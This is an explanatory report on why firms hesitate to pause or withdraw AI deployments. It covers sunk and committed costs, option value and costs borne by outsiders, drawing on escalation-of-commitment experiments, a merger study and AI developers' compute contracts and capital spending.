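# How capital commitments and adoption pressure erode firms' willingness to pause AI deployments

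## What a pause is and when it pays

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in real work, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a model that sorts insurance claims. Firms often find out how reliable a system is only once it is running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-initiated review of the evidence, notes that tests before release frequently fail to predict real-world behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A firm that gets bad news about a running system can keep using it, halt it temporarily, return to what it used before, or abandon it. Money already spent, payments still owed and competitors' adoption of AI all influence that choice.

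A *pause* is a temporary halt to the use, release or training of a system, with the intention of deciding later whether to resume. A *rollback* is a return to an earlier version or way of working, so work continues without the new system. A *withdrawal* ends a product, or one use of it, with no set plan to resume. A *delay* moves a planned release to a later date, and becomes a pause if the firm also leaves open whether to release the system at all. Because these terms describe intentions as much as actions, outsiders can find it hard to tell which one applies.

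The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Its definitions, published online by the European Commission as *Article 3*, limit the term to keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking back or disabling a system that customers already have is a "recall", so under the Act it is a recall when a maker shuts down a chatbot after a year on sale.

Two kinds of company face the decision. A *developer* builds and releases AI models or products. An *adopter* uses AI in its own work or customer service. (The Act's closest terms are "provider" and "deployer".) Many firms are both, because developers also use their own models.

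### Training, release and use

A developer can pause training, delay a release, or suspend a system that people already use. No customer depends on an unfinished model, but a developer that pauses training loses computing time, staff time and perhaps its place among rivals. Delaying a release also takes nothing away from customers, though Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

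Switching off a system already in use disrupts the people who have come to rely on it. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model and send those customers to a competitor. They expect the problem to grow as more users adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. A firm that adopts a model usually controls only its own use, and may also have to stop when the developer switches the model off.

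A pause can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues list milder measures that a developer can combine, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features, and forbidding high-stakes uses. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company learns that its model is powering a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores an old limit on requests per hour, exempts approved customers in critical work such as the emergency services, and lifts the limit some months later. At the severe end of the list, the developer takes the model off the market, cuts its power, bars redeployment until an independent review approves it, or destroys the model, which rules out resuming. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, so they don't work once anyone can download it.

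The law will require some adopters to pause. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an adopter of a "high-risk" system must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. This duty does not apply yet. An annotated edition of *Article 26* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for one class of systems, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, and afterwards for systems outside those classes, pausing is mostly a business decision.

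### Which costs count

Suppose an insurer has spent $30m fitting an AI system into its claims department. The $30m is a *sunk cost*, meaning money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. For that reason, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. They must still consider other uses for what the money bought. Servers, for instance, may have a resale value, which a firm gives up if it keeps using them to run a bad system.

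People in experiments often break the rule of ignoring past spending, an easy mistake because past spending can affect future costs. If the $30m bought a working connection to the insurer's databases, the resulting low cost of running the system next quarter counts in the decision, but the $30m itself does not.

An *avoidable cost* is a future cost that the firm escapes if it stops, such as a fee for each use. A *committed cost* is a future payment that the firm owes whether or not it uses the system, as under a take-or-pay contract, where the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it uses less. Committed costs are easy to mistake for avoidable ones because the firm has not paid them yet. Cancellation charges are due only if the firm ends a contract early, so they count as a cost of stopping. HM Treasury classes them as contingent liabilities, meaning costs that arise if some event occurs,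 and requires officials to include them in the expected cost of risk.

### A worked example

Suppose the same insurer will replace its system in three quarters anyway. Each quarter the system saves $7m and costs $3m in usage fees, which the firm avoids if it stops using the system. The system's errors cost either $2m or $10m a quarter. The firm thinks the two amounts are equally likely and cannot tell from day-to-day operations which is right. The errors might, for example, be wrongly refused claims that lead to lawsuits a year later. For simplicity, we ignore interest and assume that the firm cares only about the average outcome.

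If the firm continues, its expected error cost is half of $2m plus half of $10m, or $6m a quarter. It then expects to lose $2m each quarter ($7m − $3m − $6m), or $6m over three quarters.

If the firm stops the deployment, the work goes back to the staff and older system that can take over. This fallback is the baseline for every other figure, so stopping is worth $0.

If the firm pauses, it switches the system off for one quarter and spends $1m to find out the error rate. If errors turn out to be cheap, the firm resumes and earns 7 − 3 − 2 = $2m in each of the two remaining quarters, for a total of $4m. If they turn out to be expensive, the firm would lose $6m a quarter by resuming, so it stops for good and earns nothing. The pause is worth −1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = +$1m.

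None of these calculations includes the $30m the firm has already spent, so pausing would still rank first, stopping second and continuing last if it had spent $3m or $300m.

The pause has value only because the firm might learn something that changes what it does next; the pause itself doesn't improve the system. Economists call this *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Here it is $2m before the cost of the pause and $1m after. If the firm could learn nothing from the pause, it would lose $1m by pausing, because its best move afterwards would still be to stop. An investigation that cost more than $2m would not be worthwhile, and with two quarters left instead of three, the pause would only break even.

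The idea comes from the theory of investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now yields an expected $300 after costs, in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, building now would be better, because the year of lost sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment. A firm may also be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one.

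*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the theory to AI adoption, modelling a firm that can deploy at once, run a limited pilot, or wait. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is expected to be worth more than the pilot costs, which is close to the test for the insurer's $1m investigation. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can make firms better off waiting, if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves out rivalry between firms and assumes that an installed system always earns something before its installation cost is subtracted. The model therefore helps in deciding when to start a deployment, but hardly at all in deciding when to stop one.

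Option value can also favour keeping a system running. The insurer could restart for free, but a real firm that switches a system off may lose the team that runs it and have to pay again to rebuild. The firm may therefore do better to run the system at a small loss for a while in case conditions improve. Pindyck discusses models in which the costs of shutting down and restarting affect what firms produce. A firm that keeps running a loss-making system has not necessarily made a mistake.

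### Learning by leaving the system on

The case for pausing depends heavily on the assumption that the insurer learns nothing from ordinary operation. Suppose instead that one more quarter of use would reveal the error rate as reliably as the investigation does. Running the system for a quarter and then deciding would be worth −$2m + ½ × $4m = $0. Pausing would still be better, but only because it costs $1m, while running the system for a quarter loses an expected $2m. If the pause cost $3m, the insurer would do better to keep the system running and monitor its errors.

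Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes a similar argument for society as a whole. If regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if adoption is reversible.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, as when a side effect appears only after some years. In their model the scale of a technology can never fall, so going slowly has value because it keeps the scale smaller if bad news arrives. Their result differs from Gans's largely because they make different assumptions about whether society can undo what it has adopted. Likewise, a firm that really can switch a system off at short notice has less reason to pause on a suspicion than one that will find it harder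 to stop with every month of use.

### When outsiders bear part of the harm

So far the insurer has paid for all of its system's errors. Suppose instead that half of the cost falls on outsiders, such as claimants who accept a wrongful refusal and never complain. The firm's expected error cost then drops from $6m to $3m a quarter, so continuing earns it 7 − 3 − 3 = $1m a quarter, or $3m over three quarters.

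The value of pausing rises by less than the value of continuing. If errors are cheap, the firm now bears $1m of their cost and earns $3m in each of the two remaining quarters. If they are expensive, it bears $5m and would lose $1m a quarter, so it stops. The pause is therefore worth −$1m + ½ × $6m = $2m. Continuing is worth more, so the firm rationally continues.

| Choice | Firm, bearing all error costs | Firm, bearing half | Outsiders, bearing half | Firm and outsiders together |
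| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | −$6m | +$3m | −$9m | −$6m |
| Pause for one quarter | +$1m | +$2m | −$1m | +$1m |
| Stop | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

By continuing instead of pausing, the firm gains $1m and costs outsiders $8m. The total for everyone is the same as when the firm paid for everything, so a pause is still the best choice overall, but it is no longer the best choice for the firm, which makes the decision. In this example, the firm prefers to continue once its share of the error costs drops below about 56 percent. HM Treasury calls this kind of tipping point a switching value. British officials are supposed to count outsiders' losses as well. For example, a road scheme's appraisal includes the disruption to local businesses, though no public body pays for it. A private firm has no general duty to count such losses.

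Economists have built the same gap into their models of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society does best to adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers, and that firms choose an inefficient pace when they do not bear all of the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise assume a firm that either feels the harm less than society does or captures more than its share of the gains. These theoretical results follow from the assumption that harm falls on others. Whether it does in practice depends on the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that scores defendants before trial, whose biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the authorities that buy it. The paper also notes that some losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover, which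 caps the firm's share whatever the law provides.

### Three reasons for persisting

Bias may lead the firm to keep the system running even when a pause would be best for everyone taken together. Its managers may feel that stopping would waste the $30m and accept an expected loss of $6m to avoid that feeling. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing.

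It may also persist because managers receive distorted information. If their reports put the chance of cheap errors at 90% when it is really 50%, continuing looks worth $3.6m and pausing only $2.6m. Managers who reason well from those figures will choose to continue.

Continuing a deployment can also benefit the firm while others bear the harm. A manager who keeps a failing project going to protect their career does much the same on a smaller scale, at the shareholders' expense.

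These firms look alike from outside, and several of the pressures can act on one firm at once, but the firms respond to different changes. A biased firm would be readier to stop if it had spent less. A misinformed one would change course if accurate figures reached its leaders. Neither change would move a firm that profits while others bear the losses, because it has reason to stop only when somebody makes it bear more of them.

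Bengio and colleagues treat harm to others as an industry-wide market failure in AI. Many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. For example, when a system lets people make sexual images of someone without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not bear. Repairs after deployment also disrupt operations, which gives a firm another reason to leave a faulty system alone. Their evidence concerns these incentives, and they do not measure how often firms act on them. The law could in principle hold firms responsible for the harm, but they consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules can do so for AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the application's developer, the business that deployed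 it and the user.

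## How past spending affects decisions to stop

Psychologists have studied escalation of commitment since the 1970s, at first in experiments with student volunteers and imaginary companies. Economists have since looked for it in the records of real firms. The experimental results conflict more than popular accounts of the "sunk cost fallacy" suggest. The best evidence now comes from company mergers.

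### Responsibility for a bad decision

In 1976 the management researcher Barry Staw gave business students a case about a fictional company with falling profits. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, describe the exercise from Staw's own materials. Some students read ten years of sales and earnings for the company's two divisions, one selling to consumers and one to industry, and chose which should get an extra $10m for research and development. Half of them then learned that, five years later, their chosen division had returned to profit while the other had fallen further into loss, and half learned the reverse. All of them then split $20m between the divisions in any proportion. Other students made only this second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

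Students who had picked the failing division gave it 64.8% of the new money on average, compared with 46.0% for those who had picked the successful one. This tendency to give more to a failing division was weaker among students who had inherited the first choice. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a bad decision put in more money to make it come right.

Much of the gap between these figures reflects a general wish to help the division in trouble. Students who gave 46% to their successful division gave the other 54% to the failing one, which they had not chosen. The failing division therefore got more than half of the money from both groups, and about 11 percentage points more from the students who had chosen it. The wish to help it may have been sensible, since nobody told the students what either division would earn on new investment. Armstrong and colleagues note that a student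 could rationally justify investing in either.

Armstrong and colleagues expected to find the same bias in marketing. They changed the spending from research to advertising or product design, made every participant responsible for the first choice, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, participants put slightly less money into a failing choice than into a successful one. Across all seven, they gave their first choice an average of 54.1% of the money after bad news and 55.2% after good news. They favored it slightly whether it had failed or succeeded, perhaps out of commitment or because they still believed their original reasons for choosing it.

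A closer replication of Staw's original experiment also failed. In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) translated Staw's case into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, who simply gave more money to the more promising product. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the responsible participants to write down reasons for their first choice, a step that might help commit a person to a decision. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found little effect. More recently, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's result.

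The laboratory evidence that responsibility makes people put more money into a failing project is shaky. Even when the effect appears, it may not last. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people escalated at first but stopped as the bad news continued. An executive who gets monthly error reports is closer to that situation than to the single decision Staw studied.

### Money already spent

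Staw varied who had made the first decision, whereas Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied whether any money had already been spent on the project.

In a well-known scenario, the president of an airline company has put $10m into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper plane that does the same thing. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 students read a version in which the project had not started and the rival's better plane was already on sale. When asked whether to spend the company's last $1m of research funds on building the plane, as an employee had suggested, only 10 said yes.

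The share willing to spend fell from 85% to 17%, but the two offers differed. In the first version a further $1m buys a finished $10m plane, and in the second it buys whatever plane $1m can produce. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and reran the second version with $10m in place of $1m. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but the plane would now cost ten times as much to complete as in the first version. No version offered a finished $10m plane for $1m to a company that had spent nothing. Some of the students who voted to finish may have been correctly considering future costs.

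Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average answer was 41% when most of the money had been spent and 34% when the project had not begun. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since a $10m plane might be more likely to succeed than a $1m one. If the rest is bias, past spending makes people more optimistic as well as more stubborn, and a manager's honest forecast for a failing system may be too high even before anyone else in the firm changes it. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from their decision to do so.

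Arkes and Blumer ran a theatre experiment with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer then counted the colour-coded ticket stubs collected after each play, excluding six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 for the $13 group and 3.29 for the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

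Because people were assigned prices at random, the groups should have liked theatre equally, which makes this a much cleaner test than the aircraft one. But each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the first-half differences are only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. People who paid $13 also went no more often than people who paid $8, although a larger sunk cost should have a larger effect. The effect faded after the first half of the season. If spending on an AI system worked like a theatre ticket, it would make firms most reluctant to pause in the first months after the purchase.

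A third test, about ski trips, shows how easily such results can mislead. Students imagined buying a $100 trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that both trips fell on the same weekend and neither ticket could be returned. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. Sunk costs may not explain that choice, because 44 of 86 other students also chose the more expensive trip when they imagined winning either one for free. Perhaps they doubted that the $50 trip would be more enjoyable, despite being told to assume it.

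Arkes and Blumer tested whether people are influenced more by a sunk cost when the money is their own. A scenario with a free trip showed no significant difference, but one about an aircraft company gave some support for the idea. When students played the company's president, 85% would finish the plane, compared with 64% when they judged the company from outside.

The wider literature supports the effect of past spending more strongly than it supports Staw's experiment. In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people who have already spent more money or time escalate more. But the effect does not always appear. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios and did the opposite in a task that recorded their behaviour.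 This raises doubts about findings from hypothetical scenarios, which the literature relies on heavily.

### How an old loss can change a new choice

One explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. In this theory, each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone already deep in loss therefore feels a further loss only slightly but would be greatly relieved to get back to zero.

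Suppose a manager feels any gain or loss as the square root of its size in millions of dollars. The manager can pay $9m to keep a project going. The project has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $25m and otherwise brings in nothing. On average, this bet loses $2.75m.

Before any loss, the manager turns down a gamble with a three-in-four chance of losing $9m and a one-in-four chance of gaining $16m. The loss feels like −3 and the gain like +4, so the gamble averages −1.25, which is worse than the zero from doing nothing.

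Now suppose the project has already lost $16m. Accepting that loss by stopping feels like −4. Continuing brings a three-in-four chance of a total loss of $25m, which feels like −5, and a one-in-four chance of breaking even, which feels like 0. The average is −3.75, which is better than −4, so the manager continues. The bet is exactly as bad as before, and the manager takes it only because the starting point has changed.

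According to the theory, people also find a certain loss especially painful compared with one that is merely likely. This gives them another reason to continue the project, because stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it.

Arkes and Blumer favour a simpler motive, the desire not to look wasteful, even to oneself. In another of their scenarios, a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It is 50% faster than the company's own press and costs about half as much to run. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy it. When the company had just spent the $200,000 on a press, only 43 of 81 would, because a second press made the first look like a waste. So past spending can also stop a firm from replacing a system, even with a better and cheaper one.

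These explanations differ on how readily people would accept a pause. If people mainly dread making a loss certain, they should accept a pause more easily than a withdrawal, because the system may return to use. If they mainly fear looking wasteful, a pause is nearly as bad, since an idle system that cost $30m looks wasteful from the first day. An investigation during the pause could also confirm a suspected loss, which gives a nervous manager a reason not to start one.

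### When persisting is reasonable

Economists have long objected that people who seem to continue because of sunk costs may have good reasons for doing so, as McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010. A firm that spent heavily on a project presumably had some grounds for expecting it to work, so heavy spending can be a sign of good prospects. Past spending may also have raised the chance of success or lowered the cost of finishing, as in the aircraft scenario.

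Reputation is another reason to continue a project. A company that drops its products quickly may find customers unwilling to rely on the next one, and a manager who ends a project invites questions about who approved it. Keeping customers' trust benefits the firm, but sparing the manager those questions does not. Armstrong and colleagues observe that conduct that is irrational for the firm can be rational for a manager who wants to keep a failure off their record.

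Staying can also have option value, a concept the management scholars Jonathan O'Brien and Timothy Folta have applied to firms deciding whether to leave an industry. Past spending matters here only as a guide to what it would cost to return. A firm that spent $30m to enter and would have to spend much of that again to come back has a reason to stay through a bad year. It loses that reason if it could return cheaply, however much it spent the first time.

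All of these arguments imply, as the bias does, that firms that have spent more will take longer to stop. Simply comparing big spenders with small ones therefore cannot settle the dispute. Settling it requires a case in which two firms made the same choice for the same reasons and one of them then happened to pay more.

### A test in company mergers

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025), a study in the *Journal of Finance*, found such a case in companies that buy other companies with their own shares. Some of these merger contracts fix the number of shares the buyer will hand over. The average deal in the study closes 105 days later, and until then the price in dollars moves with the buyer's share price.

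For example, a buyer might agree to pay 2 million shares for a business when the shares trade at $50, which makes the price $100m. If the shares trade at $54 on the closing day, the business costs $108m. The buyer had already signed a binding agreement, so the extra $8m is not evidence of how much it wanted the business.

The buyer's shares might have risen because of good news about the merger itself, however. To remove that possibility, Guenzel uses only the part of the movement that comes from the stock market as a whole. The calculation takes the market's return between signing and closing, subtracts the growth one would normally expect, and adjusts for how strongly the buyer's industry tends to follow the market. The cost shock is then

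cost shock = market-driven return × share of the price paid in stock × (deal value ÷ buyer's market value).

If a buyer pays entirely in stock for a deal worth a fifth of its value, a market-driven return of 8% produces a shock equal to 1.6% of the buyer's value. No single buyer controls the market, and Guenzel found that neither deal nor buyer features predicted which deals would close after the market rose. The analysis compares deals from the same year that happened to close after a rally with those that closed after a slump.

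To see which buyers later sold what they had bought, Guenzel searched news archives and company filings for American acquisitions made between 1980 and 2016. The search found 279 fixed-share deals in which the buyer eventually sold the whole business, and Guenzel matched each with a similar deal that did not end in a sale. The median purchase cost $99m, so these were serious decisions by experienced people.

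In Guenzel's model, a manager who ignores sunk costs sells a business as soon as a buyer will pay more than it is worth to the firm. A manager who cares about sunk costs feels an extra discomfort at selling, equal to the purchase price times a number κ, and sells only when the buyer's offer exceeds the business's value to the firm by more than that amount. If κ is 0.05, a manager who paid $100m sells only when the gap is more than $5m, and one who paid $108m sells only when it is more than $5.4m. If managers ignored sunk costs, κ would be zero and the shock to the purchase price would not affect when they sell.

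An increase in the cost shock from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate at which firms later sold the acquired business by 8–9%. The gap between those percentiles is only about 1.3% of the buyer's market value, so the estimate reflects a modest surprise in the price. The study does not measure how strongly the full purchase price discourages a sale. It also does not show that sunk costs are the main influence on these decisions, as the rate of sales rose by close to 50% when the acquired business's industry was in financial distress.

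#### Ruling out other causes

A rising market could also affect later sales for reasons other than sunk cost, for instance by improving business conditions for everyone. Guenzel tested this with two placebos, meaning market movements that should have no effect if sunk cost is the cause. One used movements in the three months just after closing, when the price could no longer change. These did not predict later sales, and the estimates were close to zero.

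The other placebo used mergers whose contracts fix the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary. Market movements between signing and closing leave the cost of these deals unchanged, and again they did not predict later sales. This test is weaker because it covers only about 90 deals.

The price stayed the same in both placebos, so neither can rule out that paying more changed the acquired business itself. Guenzel concedes this and relies on other checks. The result holds after controlling for the buyer's debt, performance and ability to raise money. Buyers could also have cancelled deals that became too expensive, leaving only enthusiastic buyers in the data, but firms rarely withdraw from a share deal after the market has risen.

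#### The executive who made the purchase

Guenzel also found that the same rise in cost cut the rate at which companies sold their acquisitions by about 13% while the chief executive who made the purchase was in charge, and by about 7% after that person left. Across different versions of the analysis, the effect shrank by 30–50% with the executive's departure.

This evidence supports Staw's idea about responsibility more than most of the laboratory replications do. If the effect came from changes in the economy or in the company's finances, it would not obviously weaken when one person leaves. But the effect doesn't disappear after a departure, and the estimates for that period are too imprecise to show how much of it remains. Some of what remains may come from the board or from other managers who worked on the deal.

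Guenzel concludes that psychology matters more here than career worries. If executives persisted because a board that honours sunk costs would punish them for selling at a loss, the effect should be stronger among young executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, but it was not. It was stronger at smaller companies, at about 16% for the smallest quarter of buyers and 8% for the largest, and Guenzel treats company size as a rough measure of an executive's sophistication. The groups are small, though, and an executive near retirement may still care a great deal about how a big purchase looks.

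Tight finances weakened the effect. The same rise in cost cut sales of businesses by about 13% among firms that could raise money easily and about 6% among those that could not. A company with spare cash can afford to keep a business it should sell, while a company short of cash may have to sell regardless of what its managers want.

For acquisitions that the market had made more expensive, Guenzel estimated how much sooner the buyer would have sold the business without the extra cost. The average was 87 days and the median was 38. Over that interval, the buyers' shares did 3.9% worse than their industry on average. The delay may have caused this underperformance, but poor performance can also lead companies to sell businesses, so Guenzel treats the figure as only suggestive.

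The merger evidence answers most of the economists' objections, at least for this kind of decision. The extra cost carried no information about the acquired business and did not change the cost of buying it back later. Reputation is harder to exclude, because selling a $108m purchase for $80m may embarrass an executive more than selling a $100m purchase for the same price. The study shows that firms keep acquired businesses longer because of costs they cannot recover. This is a mistake from the owners' point of view, whether it comes from the executive's own thinking or from fear of the board.

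### From mergers to AI deployments

Guenzel's data and the experiments by Staw and by Arkes and Blumer do not concern AI. Guenzel expects sunk costs to matter in research and development, where firms spend large sums they mostly cannot recover, and in venture capital, but calls this more speculative. In interviews Guenzel cites, one venture capitalist said that "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away". Training a large model is research spending of this kind. Firms that adopt AI also cannot recover most of what they spend on fitting a system into their databases and retraining staff.

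The closest parallel is an expensive deployment with one clearly responsible executive, at a firm with plenty of cash. If acquisitions are any guide, that firm would be slow to end a failing system, and somewhat quicker once the executive had left. The size of the effect may differ, because buyers in Guenzel's study owned a business for a median of about three years before selling it, while an AI model can be out of date in months. A 38-day delay is short for an acquired company, but a claims system that wrongly refuses customers could do a lot of damage in that time.

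A pause is also a different decision from the ones in these studies. Staw's students divided new money between two divisions, Arkes and Blumer's participants decided whether to finish a plane or go to a play, and Guenzel's executives sold a business for good. None of them could pause for a few weeks before deciding. A manager who pauses a project can still hope the money will prove well spent, so sunk costs may discourage a pause less than a withdrawal. This is a guess from the theory, and the opposite might be true for a manager who dreads what an investigation will find.

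Testing this on AI would run into the problem that Guenzel had to solve. Firms that spend the most on AI are probably those that expect the most from it, so finding that they are slowest to switch it off would be weak evidence that past spending is the reason. A good test would need a cost that changed by chance after the firm had committed. For example, a European company that agreed to pay a fixed dollar fee for a system, without hedging against currency movements, would end up paying more or less than planned for reasons unrelated to the system. Researchers could then compare how readily firms that paid more and firms that paid less stopped using their systems after paying the fee.

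Changes of leadership are also hard to interpret. Companies are generally more likely to sell an acquired business after the chief executive who bought it has gone, but Guenzel points out that a new chief executive may have different information or beliefs, or may have been hired to change course. Likewise, when an AI project ends soon after its sponsor leaves, the sponsor may have kept it going because of money already spent, or the successor may think less of the technology.

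## How contracts, debt and investors raise the cost of a pause

Managers who ignore money already spent can still have a sound financial reason not to pause. In the opening example, the insurer pays a $3m quarterly fee only when it uses the system. Suppose it has instead signed a take-or-pay contract and owes $3m in each of the three remaining quarters, whether or not it uses the system. The fee is now a committed cost. The system still saves $7m a quarter, and its errors still cost either $2m or $10m, with equal odds.

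The insurer still loses $6m over the three quarters if it continues, because it would have paid the fee anyway. Stopping used to cost nothing, but now costs $9m in fees for a system that nobody uses.

If the insurer pauses, it pays $3m for the idle quarter and $1m for the investigation. If errors turn out cheap, it resumes and earns $2m in each of the two remaining quarters, as before. If they are expensive, it stops and pays another $6m in fees. The pause is therefore worth −3 − 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −$5m.

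| Choice | Fee owed only for use | Fee owed regardless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | −$6m | −$6m |
| Pause for one quarter | +$1m | −$5m |
| Stop | $0 | −$9m |

Pausing is still the best choice, but its advantage over continuing has fallen from $7m to $1m, even though the system is as unreliable as before and nobody has reasoned badly. Stopping has also dropped from second place to last. This matters if an investigation would cost more than $2m, which is too much to be worthwhile under either contract. An insurer that pays by use would then stop the system, while one with a take-or-pay contract would keep it running.

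If the insurer pays the $3m quarterly fee only when it uses the system, it should switch the system off once errors cost more than $4m a quarter, because the fee and errors together then exceed the $7m saving. If it owes the fee even when the system is off, it should switch the system off only once errors cost more than $7m.

The contract also makes it more attractive to learn the error rate by leaving the system on. If three months of ordinary use would reveal that rate, running the system for those months and then deciding is now worth −$3m, which is $2m more than pausing. When the insurer paid by use, pausing was better by $1m.

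The effect is even larger if outsiders bear half of the error costs. An insurer that pays by use would still stop if it learned that errors were expensive. With a take-or-pay contract, it would keep using the system even then, because the system saves $7m a quarter and the insurer bears only $5m of the damage. The investigation therefore has no value to the insurer under that contract, since no finding could change its decision.

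### Computing contracts

AI developers sign contracts of this kind on a far larger scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $900.9bn in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the 10 November version of its stock market listing prospectus. Of that, $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6bn by the end of 2030. Some of the agreements may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use.

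Anthropic's customers have made few commitments to keep buying. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic paused a product, much of the revenue would stop at once, but many of its bills would still be due.

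Businesses that adopt Claude can usually pause more easily, since they stop paying usage fees when they stop using it. But Kahn also found that Anthropic was steering large customers towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with lower prices in exchange for a fixed minimum payment. A customer that accepts such a deal is in the same position as the insurer with the take-or-pay contract. The arrangement suits both sides while the system works, but the developer's need for steady income can make its customers slower to switch the system off.

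Developers accept these terms partly because flexible computing is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567m in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to a $2.0bn charge for a donation programme and $5.0bn of computing under short-term commitments, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic said the short-term capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer that wants to remain free to pause therefore has to pay more for computing in every quarter it keeps operating.

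Developers also fear running short of computing capacity. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so actual growth should be higher about nine times in ten. That leaves some room for disappointing sales and could also allow for a short pause.

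These contracts are less binding than their headline totals suggest. Anthropic's deal for computing from SpaceX, for example, costs $1.25bn a month until May 2029, or up to $45bn. According to the investor site inter.capital, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At any time, then, Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75bn. But a developer that halts work for six weeks saves nothing by giving 90 days' notice, so even a cancellable contract is a committed cost during a pause that short.

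### Capital spending in 2026

The companies that build most of the data centres have also made large commitments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the forecasts that four of them gave investors for capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers). The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
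| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | at least $140bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | at least $640bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5bn in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Early guidance for 2027 pointed to further increases, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

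Money already spent on a data centre is sunk, so the size of these totals is not in itself a reason to keep any system running. But idle equipment loses value. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. A server left unused for three months loses one twenty-fourth of that life. If Alphabet left the servers and networking equipment it bought that quarter idle for three months, it would waste up to about $1.4bn.

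The payments still to come are larger. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924bn, plus $152bn in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta has agreed to invest a fifth of the $41bn cost of two data centre projects, and to pay rent on the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. These obligations give both companies a strong interest in high overall demand for computing, but do not commit either to a particular AI product, because they pay for many kinds of infrastructure.

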